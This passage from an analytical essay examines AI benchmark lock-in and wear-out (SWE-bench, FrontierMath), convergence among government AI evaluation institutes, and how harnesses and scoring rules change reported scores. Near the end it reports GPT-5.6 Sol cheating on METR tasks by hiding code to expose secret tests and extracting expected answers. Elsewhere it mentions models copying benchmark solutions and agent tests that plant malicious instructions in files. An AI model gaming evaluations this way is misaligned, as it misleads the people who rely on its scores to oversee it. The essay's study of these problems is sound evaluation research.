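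Their simulation is almost the reverse of the one by Cebrian and colleagues. In one, developers respond to benchmarks, which arrive in a fixed order and are never retired. In the other, evaluators choose freely among benchmarks, but no developer trains a model to do well on them. Neither simulation shows users abandoning a test because its use has made it worthless.

### Popularity and lifespan

The payoffs for evaluators who share a method can also include this wear. Suppose a new test is worth 3 to each user by itself, plus 1 for every other user. Each user runs it four times a month, and every run lowers its value to each user by 0.05, because a few more questions leak or a developer learns a little more about how to raise the score.

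With ten users, the test is initially worth 3 + 9 = 12 to each of them. They run it 40 times a month, which lowers that value by 2 each month, so the test is worthless after six months. With five users, it is initially worth 7 and loses 1 a month, so it lasts seven months.

| Users | Value to each at first | Loss per month | Months until worthless | Months until a lone user gains by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
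| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 22 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.75 |

Popularity makes the test more valuable but shortens its life. Users still benefit overall, because with ten users each gets 36 units of value over the test's life (an average of 6 a month for six months), compared with 24.5 each when there are five.

The last column assumes that an equally good new test is available and that switching is free. A user who moves alone gets 3 from the new test. With ten users, the old test is worth more than 3 to each of them for the first 4.5 months, so nobody leaves alone, although all ten would be better off if they moved together. This is lock-in, but it ends without anyone having to organise a move. Narayanan's claim would hold for most of such a test's life, but not at the end.

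The result can change if tests also lose value for reasons unrelated to their use. Suppose general progress in AI lowers each test's value by another 1 a month. The ten-user test then lasts four months and the five-user test three and a half. Popularity shortens a test's life only when general progress lowers its value by less than 0.4 a month. Above that rate, the popular test lasts longer because it starts with more value.

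### OpenAI's two exits from SWE-bench

SWE-bench gives a model a real software project and a report of a problem that the project's programmers once fixed. The model has to change the code so that automated tests pass. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, 500 of these tasks that people had checked, and AI developers soon reported scores on it with most major releases.

OpenAI gave up the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also said that models had learned from the problems and their solutions in training.

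At least 82 of the roughly 138 tasks in the audit were faulty, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that always wrote correct code but could not guess what the faulty tests required would score at most about 84%. The best models were already within about 3 points of that.

These faults were already present in August 2024, when the benchmark had no users, so use did not cause them. OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks. Use later contaminated the benchmark, but its low ceiling would have made it nearly useless for testing the best models anyway. Popularity may have helped people find the faults, since few would pay for an audit of a test whose scores nobody reports.

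OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which researchers at Scale AI had introduced the previous September. It has 1,865 tasks, some of them private, and its designers meant it to resist contamination. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) switched its public dashboard to the new test, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that developers were switching too. Anthropic and the Chinese developer Z.AI cited Pro scores when they released models in 2026, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog.

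The successor wore out faster. Scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to NeuronFeed, a news site. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and stopped recommending the test, less than five months after it had begun to. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied the solution from the project's record of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

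A score of 80.3% on a benchmark where 30% of tasks are broken doesn't prove cheating, because some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass. Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of tasks had tests that checked too little, so a wrong solution could pass. These tasks could account for much of the 10.3 points above 70%, but so could the copying that Artificial Analysis found.

Narayanan's argument helps to explain who left first. Anyone who relies on previously published scores to compare a new model with older ones has a strong reason to stay with the same benchmark. CAIS has a weaker reason, because it runs all the models itself under the same settings and can rebuild the comparisons on a new test. OpenAI could leave because a successor already had published scores to compare against. By publicly recommending that successor, OpenAI also showed others where to go, which should have reduced their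 fear of moving alone. However, OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has a stake in when they are retired.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists it. Epoch had made a major upgrade to its software for running the test in February 2026, the same month OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. A research group that tracks progress over years also has more use for an old series of results than a company announcing its latest model.

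### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

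Wide use is less likely to have worn out Tier 4, because experts wrote its problems for the benchmark, whereas the SWE-bench tasks came from public software projects with the solutions attached. Models' general progress in mathematics could have exhausted Tier 4 even if only Epoch had ever used it.

Branford and Kraft point out that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, that both organisations kept this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This is a serious weakness in the arrangement, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

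Use is not clearly the main reason for the exit in any of the three cases. Contamination was an important part of the case against SWE-bench Verified, faulty tasks undermined both coding benchmarks, and better models probably exhausted Tier 4. The worked example is right that a common test can lose its dominance quickly, but its claim that popularity shortens a test's life remains unproven. Testing that claim would require comparing how long popular benchmarks and equally hard but obscure ones can distinguish the best models.

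The three benchmarks are also a biased sample, because abandoned benchmarks attract attention. Evaluators still report GPQA-Diamond, which is older than all three.

### What carries over to the successor

A defender of Narayanan could reply that people who left SWE-bench in February 2026 only moved to another test with the same name and the same kind of task. MMLU-Pro similarly followed MMLU, and SuperGLUE followed the language benchmark GLUE. On this view, people replace the questions but remain locked in to the type of test.

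The coding case gives this some support. Evaluators left one benchmark partly because its tests were unfair, then adopted Pro, which has the same weakness. CAIS describes Pro as a harder benchmark inspired by the original SWE-bench design. Its public tasks cover four programming languages instead of one, but they still come from real projects and are scored with automatic tests. The Decoder attributes Pro's faults to this method. The programmer who fixed a bug wrote tests for that particular fix, and these can reject another fix that works just as well.

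Shared software and experience better explain why the same type of test survived the move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro. A team that has built a system for running code changes against automatic tests can reuse most of it, and readers already know roughly what a SWE-bench score means. The need for comparisons can't explain it, because a score of 80.9% on Verified can't be compared with 23.3% on Pro to find the better model. Anyone who moved to Pro lost the old comparisons, just as they would have with an unrelated benchmark. Converting scores between the two tests can recover some of those comparisons if enough models have taken both.

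The SWE-bench design may also survive because it is a good one. Fixing real bugs is closer to a programmer's job than answering multiple-choice questions about code, and careful reviewers can repair or remove unfair tests. In June 2026, for example, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Showing that the SWE-bench design is locked in would require finding a better design that evaluators refuse to adopt, and the failure of two versions is not enough evidence.

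A benchmark may have a longer-lasting effect on the models that researchers build. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) observes that money and talent go to methods that do well on current benchmarks. Those methods then do even better, while others lack the software and computing power to catch up. Seven of GLUE's nine tasks involved comparing two pieces of text, which suits transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask how much this helped transformers become dominant, and which other approaches researchers neglected as a result.

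If GLUE had this effect, replacing the benchmark did not undo it. Researchers now have software written for transformers and years of experience with them, and they design new benchmarks with transformers in mind. Eriksson and colleagues cite a similar argument by Koch and Peterson, who partly blame narrow benchmarks for the decline of several other methods after deep learning took off around 2014.

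Neither argument shows that a neglected method would have done better. Transformers have succeeded at many tasks outside GLUE, which suggests that they would have become popular without it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li say nobody knows how well one alternative, Bayesian models, would perform with the same investment. Liebowitz and Margolis raised the same objection to the QWERTY story.

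## How far the government institutes have converged

Any agreement to use a particular benchmark is likely to be short-lived, because benchmarks become less useful over time. Government institutes have so far agreed mainly on how to run and report tests, and these methods can be reused as benchmarks change. The institutes reach these agreements through the Network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

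### From San Francisco to Seoul

The US institute founded the Network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The members ran their first joint test in San Francisco that month and later ran a second. The European Commission reported that they published the results of a third in July 2025, to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver.

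At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* links the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

In February 2026 the members published a preliminary consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out in eight points. Evaluators should:

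- have a clear objective
- make their tests transparent and repeatable
- decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its ordinary performance
- check the quality of their results
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- include estimates of uncertainty
- consider different languages and cultures

Few evaluators would object to any of these, but the five questions the members left open are more contentious. They had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm, what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much information to share, or how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone. They also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be.

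UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the answers that individual institutes had given to three of these questions by July. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details such as datasets on biological weapons. France advised evaluators with few resources to start by asking which decision a test will inform. But each of these papers came from a single member, and the best-practice guide that the Network completed the same month still lists prioritisation as an open question.

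### Joint tests of AI agents

The third joint exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member of the Network except the United States. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

Singapore's strand had 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Most came from seven public datasets, and Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Some tasks asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Still others were innocent but could easily go wrong, such as a request to post a list of tweets when one contained a password. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Two models acted as agents,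 one large with closed weights and one smaller with open weights. Two other models judged what the agents did, and people checked the verdicts.

Singapore ran these tests on its own harness, Moonshot, and gave the other institutes instructions for annotating the results. France and Korea also ran their own variations. This kind of collaboration requires little convergence, because an institute can check answers in its own language without installing Moonshot. But because the main results come from one harness, they can't show how much the choice of harness matters. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the aim is to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

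The Singaporean and Korean institutes made the missing comparison in June 2026. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents leak data during 12 ordinary tasks, such as handling a refund or preparing for a new employee. Each institute contributed six of the tasks. Both used the same three models as agents, the same scoring criteria and the same fourth model to simulate the user and judge the results.

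However, each institute built its own software. Singapore used an in-house pipeline, while Korea built on Inspect, the UK institute's harness. In Singapore's version the simulated user talked directly to the agent, whereas in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Both institutes ran every model ten times on every task. The table shows how often a model did everything correctly and without mishandling any data.

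| Model | Singapore's tasks, Singapore's software | Singapore's tasks, Korea's software | Korea's tasks, Singapore's software | Korea's tasks, Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs differ by less than 5 points, which could easily be chance with at most 60 runs in each cell. The sixth, Model B on Singapore's tasks, differs by 23 points. Chance would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in a hundred, so the probability of seeing at least one among six comparisons is roughly one in twenty. The difference in software probably mattered for that pair, but the evidence is only moderate.

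The rankings changed more when the institutes counted how many of the correctness criteria each model met. On Korea's tasks, Singapore's software put Model B first with 93.5%, C second with 89.7% and A last with 86.4%. Korea's software put A first with 90.2%, B second with 84.5% and C last with 74.2%.

Both institutes left unfinished runs out of their scores, which may explain much of the gap for Model C. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, so the exclusion removed eight of Model C's 60 runs from Singapore's results on these tasks and none from Korea's. If those eight runs had counted and Model C had failed every criterion in them, its score in Singapore would have been 79.0%, and the gap between the institutes would have been about 5 points instead of 15.5.

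Both institutes found that Model B met the largest share of the safety criteria, so the difference in software did not change which model ranked as safest. Baek and colleagues treated the differences in setup as part of the experiment, but they had also tried to align the two environments. They concluded that results are difficult to reproduce with independently built pipelines, even on the same tasks.

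### What the July 2026 guide settles

The Network's guide covers existing, automatically scored tests. Some of its advice is specific, such as the three-way split of a benchmark's questions. The guide also advises evaluators to report the uncertainty in their results and to number each version of a test so that readers can tell a bug fix from a change in design. It advises them to read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as a model searching online for the answers, and to report any case where a model writes that it is being tested.

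The guide is less specific about the settings that affect scores. The Network asks evaluators to document settings such as reasoning time and the randomness of a model's answers, but doesn't specify values. The number of attempts per question depends on the evaluator's budget, and the recommended sizes of the tuning and final sets are only a rule of thumb. Two evaluators could therefore follow the guide in full and publish scores that aren't comparable, although a careful reader should be able to see why.

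Much of the guide's detail is in other documents. The Network cites the US draft, NIST AI 800-2, about ten times in the guide, and also draws on it for the guide's three principles of test design: comparability, realistic conditions and control of costs. The guide cites the initial public draft, which NIST could revise in ways that the other members never agreed to. The guide would then depend on either outdated American advice or advice that only the Americans had approved.

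Besides US material, the guide draws heavily on the UK institute's protocol in its section on elicitation, and for several practical matters it refers readers to a Singaporean starter kit for testing AI applications. The members with the most developed guidance have therefore kept their own documents, and the Network's guide links them more than it replaces them.

The list of what the guide leaves out is long. It excludes:

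- **agent tests**
- **red-teaming**, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards
- **propensity tests**, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can
- **human uplift studies**, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with, say, an internet search

It also leaves out assessments that need specialist expertise, the newer field of open-world evaluations, and advice on building tests or interpreting their results.

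These omissions matter to a government worried about misuse. A high score on a biology benchmark suggests that a model knows a lot of biology. Red-teaming would show whether its safeguards can stop a malicious user from reaching that knowledge, and an uplift study would show whether the user could do anything with it. The Network says it started with automated tests because they will probably be among the first that new evaluators run. It also notes that many of the guide's practices apply to agent tests, and refers readers to other work on agent tests, including a protocol from METR.

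The members' joint experiments and their written agreement therefore cover different things. The third exercise and the Singapore–Korea study both tested agents, but the guide excludes agent tests. In the February consensus, the members called for attention to different languages, and they put a great deal of work into languages in the third exercise, but the guide contains no recommendation about them. UK AISI says the members plan to work on agents next. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, said in November 2026 that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*).

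Some of these gaps come from the US draft, which also concentrates on what models can do. In comments to NIST, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy alone is not a sufficient objective and asked NIST to cover reliability too in the final version.

Of the four layers at which evaluators can agree, the institutes have made real progress on one.

| Layer | What the institutes agree on | What they leave open |
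|---|---|---|
| Task sets | How to judge whether a benchmark suits its purpose | Which benchmarks to use |
| Software and record formats | Using an established harness and keeping full logs | Which harness and which log format |
| Procedures and reporting | Separating tuning from final scoring, documenting settings, reporting uncertainty | The settings themselves and the form of reports |
| Terms and thresholds | A short glossary | What any score means for a decision |

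At the first layer, the US is building its own testing programme. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary scheme that tests models on blind data. It will begin with a few tasks and outside models and expand in four phases. If it becomes popular, it could give evaluators a common set of tasks without any agreement in the Network.

### Inspect and Moonshot

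A harness's installed base is the users, past results, tools and trained staff already tied to it, and the number of organisations that use the harness is a rough measure of that base. Inspect's documented users include the UK institute, which made it, the Korean institute and Epoch AI. METR also switched to Inspect from its own harness, Vivaria. Singapore used Moonshot for the third joint exercise, and the Network still recommended it as an example in July 2026. The guide mentions Moonshot every time it mentions Inspect, but doesn't compare them.

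The number of Inspect users is a poor measure of how hard it would be for each to leave, because a team that ran one study on it counts the same as a team that has written hundreds of tests for it. Korea falls somewhere between the two, since its study involved 12 tasks and a good deal of custom software, but the tasks also exist in Singapore's pipeline.

If adoption reinforces itself strongly, some institutes should eventually drop their own methods to match the others. The published record contains no clear case of a government institute doing this. METR did, but it is a nonprofit. Korea's use of Inspect would be an example only if Korea had given up its own harness. Singapore used Moonshot in the third exercise and a different in-house pipeline in the study with Korea, so it changed methods without moving closer to its partner. The two institutes deliberately built separate software for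 that study to test whether this would affect the findings, so Singapore's choice isn't evidence that it rejected Inspect.

The lack of cases in which an institute dropped its own method is only weak evidence against self-reinforcement. The institutes are young, and some may never have had a method to drop. They can also borrow each other's methods for a single project, as the members did when they annotated results from Moonshot, and so get comparable results without switching permanently.

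### Four explanations for the agreement

Institutes will come to agree if they influence one another or if they respond separately to the same thing. Four explanations for the agreement are plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Earlier adoption | Each institute that adopts a method makes the next more likely to, and some give up methods of their own |
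| A common sponsor | The agreement follows the sponsor's documents and stalls if the sponsor withdraws |
| Better quality | Institutes agree where a method has clear advantages, and would use it even if nobody else did |
| Expected legal demand | The agreement follows what laws require, and members with such laws move first |

The quality of the recommended practices explains most of the guide's content. An evaluator with no peers would still benefit from keeping its final questions separate and checking its automated grader against human judgments, because otherwise its results would be misleading. The advice to consider whether others have reported results on a benchmark is one of the few recommendations whose value depends on other users. The members have also agreed on the more mature kinds of testing and postponed agent testing, where Singapore and Korea found that their results could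 differ. But quality doesn't explain the choice of software, since the guide offers no evidence that Inspect or Moonshot is better than other harnesses.

The sponsor explanation also has support. NIST said the February consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts" (CAISI is the US institute) and named the draft of AI 800-2 as one of them. NIST has an interest in claiming credit, but the references in the July guide support its claim. Members could have followed the US draft both because it was good and because the US had already done the work.

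The prediction about a sponsor's withdrawal has been partly tested. The third exercise went ahead without the US listed as a participant. In April 2026 the US institute hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, Congress was asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The Network still completed its guide in July. By then the UK was the coordinator. Its institute has about eight times the budget of the US one, which gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. The Network can evidently continue with a weaker US role, but how it would do without the UK is untested.

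Expected laws may have encouraged the institutes to write the guide, but there is little sign that they determined its content. A footnote mentions the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible. However, the guide does not cover how to interpret results, which a regulator would most need, and members outside the EU agreed to the same text.

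Earlier adoption is the hardest explanation to test. The Network listed the same ten members in December 2025 and July 2026, so there are no newcomers whose choices could show whether the existing group attracts others. Even a full record of ten choices might not be enough. Suppose each institute has an 80% chance of choosing a particular harness, regardless of what the others do. On average, four of the first five and four of the last five will choose it. If institutes instead influence each other, and the chance rises steadily from 60% for the first to 100% for the last, the averages are about 3.4 and 4.6. That difference of about 1.1 is smaller than the typical variation from chance alone, about 1.3.

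On the evidence so far, good practice and the work of two well-placed institutes explain the agreement better than self-reinforcement does. Network effects may still influence the choice of software. To find out, a researcher would need to know when each institute adopted its harness, what it used before, and whether the other users affected its decision.

### What the US wants from the Network

In its February statement, NIST said the US institute takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promised to keep advocating for both US interests and high-quality measurement science. Other members presumably have national interests too, even if they state them less directly.

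The US benefits from comparable tests and from other countries adopting its approach. It can easily pursue both aims while the Network builds on an American draft. If the other members came to prefer a different basis for their guidance, the US would have to choose between a common method and its own. It has not yet had to make that choice, so its cooperation so far is not evidence of what it would do.

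A dispute over access to models shows how US policy can affect the Network without any disagreement about methods. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure. This kept the UK institute from testing them early. The administration reversed its position in October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident that the UK could test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

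The guide doesn't cover access to models, so the US broke no agreement in the Network by restricting it. Still, a common method is much less useful to an institute that cannot get the models it wants to test. The UK institute coordinates the Network and maintains one of its main tools, but neither role gives it a right to test an American model.

The US institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute its findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it more attention and money. The more immediate problem for the other institutes is that the US institute has stopped publishing, so they can't compare their results with its results even if it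 follows every recommendation in the guide.

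## Rival preferences and hidden departures

The US wants comparable evaluations and wants other countries to adopt American methods. If another government wants the same for its own methods, the two agree that there should be a common standard but disagree about which one.

### Two standards that would both hold

Suppose institute A prefers method X and institute B prefers method Y. If both use the same method, the institute that prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they use different methods, both get 0.

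| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both institutes use X, B would prefer that they both use Y, but switching alone would reduce B's payoff from 2 to 0. A is in the same position if both use Y. So once they share a standard, no penalties are needed to keep them on it. They disagree about which standard to share, and each gets 1 point more if they share the one it prefers.

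An institute can lose far more than 1 point by holding out. If each insists on its favourite, both get 0. In one equilibrium, each institute chooses at random and picks its favourite 60% of the time. They then match 48% of the time and average 1.2 points each, less than the 2 that either would get by giving in at once.

One solution is a side payment. If the institute that gets its favourite does work worth 0.5 for the other, such as translating documents or training staff, both end up with 2.5. Another is for one institute to commit first. If A has already built its tests on X and would lose too much by changing them, B does best by using X too. High switching costs are usually a burden, but here they help A get its way.

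### Who gets their way

Stephen Krasner, a political scientist, argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that international disputes over broadcasting, the radio spectrum and telecommunications were mostly about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. States were not failing to notice an arrangement that would have suited everyone, and relative power largely explained the results. States created common rules for the radio spectrum, where no state could settle the matter alone, and changed those rules as power shifted. They created none for satellite observation of other countries, where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles.

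Power can change the payoffs. If A could withhold something worth more than 3 to B whenever B used Y, B would use X whatever A did. Early access to new AI models might be valuable enough. The US restricted the UK institute's access in 2026, though not because of a disagreement over methods.

*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) argues that power is not the whole explanation. It examines ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together produce about 80% of international product standards. The US and Europe are about equally powerful, so if power decided the outcome, their firms should be about equally happy with these bodies. In a survey from 2001 and 2002 with 1,385 responses, 93% of European firms wanted standards to be developed primarily at the international level, compared with 52% of American firms. Initial proposals for new standards also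 differed from American firms' existing practice more often than from European firms'.

Büthe and Mattli attribute this to domestic institutions. A European country usually has one national standards body, which passes information down to firms and takes a single position to ISO. The US has hundreds of competing bodies, which share what they know about international projects only with their own members. Timing matters because ISO settles a standard's scope first and its details later, and does not reopen a finished stage unless members reject the whole draft. Firms on both sides of the Atlantic said that getting involved early was the main reason they succeeded. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli likewise conclude that influence depends on timely information and a single voice, not on a state's economic power.

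A simpler cause of some of the European advantage could be that each country has one vote at the final stages, so Europe has many and the US has one. But the gap in initial proposals is harder to explain this way, because proposals come long before the final vote.

If Büthe and Mattli are right, NIST's offer to write the first draft of an international standard on AI testing is more valuable than it looks, because the draft may set the standard's scope and terms before NIST loses its special influence over the text. But a separate standards body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would add to the fragmentation that has weakened American firms at ISO.

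### When two standards can both last

Suppose ten institutes form two blocs of five, and each bloc has its own method. Each institute gains 1 a year for every other member of its bloc that produces comparable results. It also values its own bloc's method at 2 a year more than the other method, perhaps because it suits local languages or laws. The outcome then depends on how much each institute values comparable results from the other bloc.

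| Value of comparability with each institute in the other bloc | Gain from switching | Loss if one institute switches alone | Loss to each if the whole bloc switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 2 |

An institute that switches loses the benefit of 2 from its preferred method. If it switches without the rest of its bloc, it also loses comparability with the four other members.

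In the first row, both standards last even if the members of each bloc can easily plan to switch together. In the third, any institute would gain by leaving its bloc, even if no other member did. In the second, no institute leaves on its own, but either bloc would gain 1 per member if its members switched together. The other bloc would then gain 3 per member without doing anything, so each has a reason to wait for the other to switch.

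Institutes will therefore not leave a bloc one at a time if comparability is worth more within the bloc than across blocs. A whole bloc could still switch together unless the local advantages of its method, or its switching costs, exceed what it would gain from comparability with the other bloc.

Büthe and Mattli describe a close parallel in car safety. American and European regulators use different crash-test dummies, which are measuring instruments much like AI evaluations. Both sides took part in the 2004 agreement on a "World Side Impact Dummy", but in 2010 manufacturers still had to do at least two sets of tests. The regulators may have felt little urgency because the manufacturers paid for the second set.

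Comparability can also become more valuable. The US uses letter-size paper and most of the world uses A4, a difference that hardly mattered until people began sending documents abroad electronically to be printed there.

The US and Europe look less divided over AI evaluation than over car regulation. Both agreed to the Network's July guide. But the American draft behind much of it is voluntary, whereas the EU's code of practice is a way for developers to comply with a binding law, so the two may still diverge over what a developer has to prove. China is outside the Network and has not signed the Paris call, which makes it the most likely centre of a second bloc. Its test results may still be compatible with the Network's, but evaluators would have to test the same models under both methods to find out, as Singapore and Korea did with their two pipelines.

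The loss from such a split depends partly on who has access to the models. Anyone can download a model with open weights and run their own tests, so a foreign institute's score adds little. If only one country's institute has tested a closed model, that institute's score may be the only independent one available, so comparability matters much more.

### Why rivals may prefer to differ

In the examples so far, everyone gains when others use the same method. Companies that compete for the same customers may not.

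Internet service providers had to choose between two incompatible standards for 56K modems, which connected home computers to the internet by telephone. In *Coordination versus Differentiation in a Standards War*, Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2004) found that providers were less likely to adopt the standard that more of their competitors had adopted. The market did not standardise until a government organisation intervened, although people in the industry had expected everyone to settle on one of the two.

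The economists suggest that providers were trying to set themselves apart, although they call this speculation. A provider that chose a different standard from its neighbours would have the owners of compatible modems to itself instead of competing for the same customers. Government institutes don't compete for customers in this way, so the example applies mainly to AI developers.

A developer can set itself apart by choosing which benchmarks to report. Suppose two models are equally good, and each of ten benchmarks is equally likely to favour either of them. If a developer can pick three results after seeing all ten, it can show three wins about 95% of the time. If it has to name the three beforehand, it wins all of them only one time in eight. In 89% of cases, each developer could publish three wins over the other. Real benchmarks tend to rank models in similar orders, which makes this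 harder but not impossible.

The results table in OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* shows how hard it can be to compare models. Of its 40 rows, only seven have scores for all five models that OpenAI compares with Astra, and 13 have no score for any other company's model. OpenAI labels eight rows as internal tests. Astra leads in 21 of the 27 rows that include a rival company's model.

OpenAI's table includes five rows in which another company's model scored higher. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, on which OpenAI's Astra got 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 65.0%. The blanks in the table may have innocent causes, such as a rival that never published a score. Readers could press developers to fill in the blanks by treating each one as a bad result, but they cannot do this for tests that a developer ran and left out of the table entirely.

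Published scores can also change after readers have seen them. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then 83%. Some changes helped Anthropic, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested requiring developers to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

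### The same benchmark with two harnesses

Readers can see that something is missing when a table has a blank, but a change inside a shared method is harder to notice because the benchmark's name stays the same.

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, obtained with two different harnesses, are an example. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other also preserves the model's reasoning and summarises the record when it gets too long. In July, OpenAI had found that the same two changes raised the score of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public puzzles.

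The harness affected Astra's scores more than reasoning effort did. ARC Prize tested six levels of effort on each harness. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness, but 96.7% on the other even at the lowest setting, "none".

ARC Prize disclosed all of this on launch day and said it would label and report both kinds of result from then on. It treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between companies and the other as a measure of what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, and both are reasonable things to measure.

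OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score of 99.9% in its opening paragraph and mentioned the harness in a footnote. There, OpenAI disclosed that two settings differed for Astra, but not that Sol's 7.8%, shown beside Astra's score, came from the standard harness. A reader with only OpenAI's page could have learned that Astra's setup was unusual, but would have needed ARC Prize's table to learn that it added 37 points.

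The same row gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2%. According to TNW, that model later cleared every level using a harness Nvidia built. Nvidia's harness may have helped in ways that OpenAI's did not, so this is not a fair comparison with Astra either. But the result suggests that much of the 70-point gap in OpenAI's table came from the software.

### Three results from the same runs

Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. For example, Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

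The 50% time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly in six, failing in eight and cheating in six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon is longer than these tasks only under the last rule.

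METR's usual rule makes sense for judging whether a model did the work it was asked to do. But it can understate ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs avoids assuming that it couldn't, but in this case that left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The usual rule also depends on METR noticing the cheating, since undetected cheating counts as a success.

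METR disclosed all three results and said none was a robust measurement. If it had followed its normal practice and published only the first, readers would have seen an interval with an upper bound of 40 hours. They could not have worked out the other figures without knowing which runs METR had marked as cheating.

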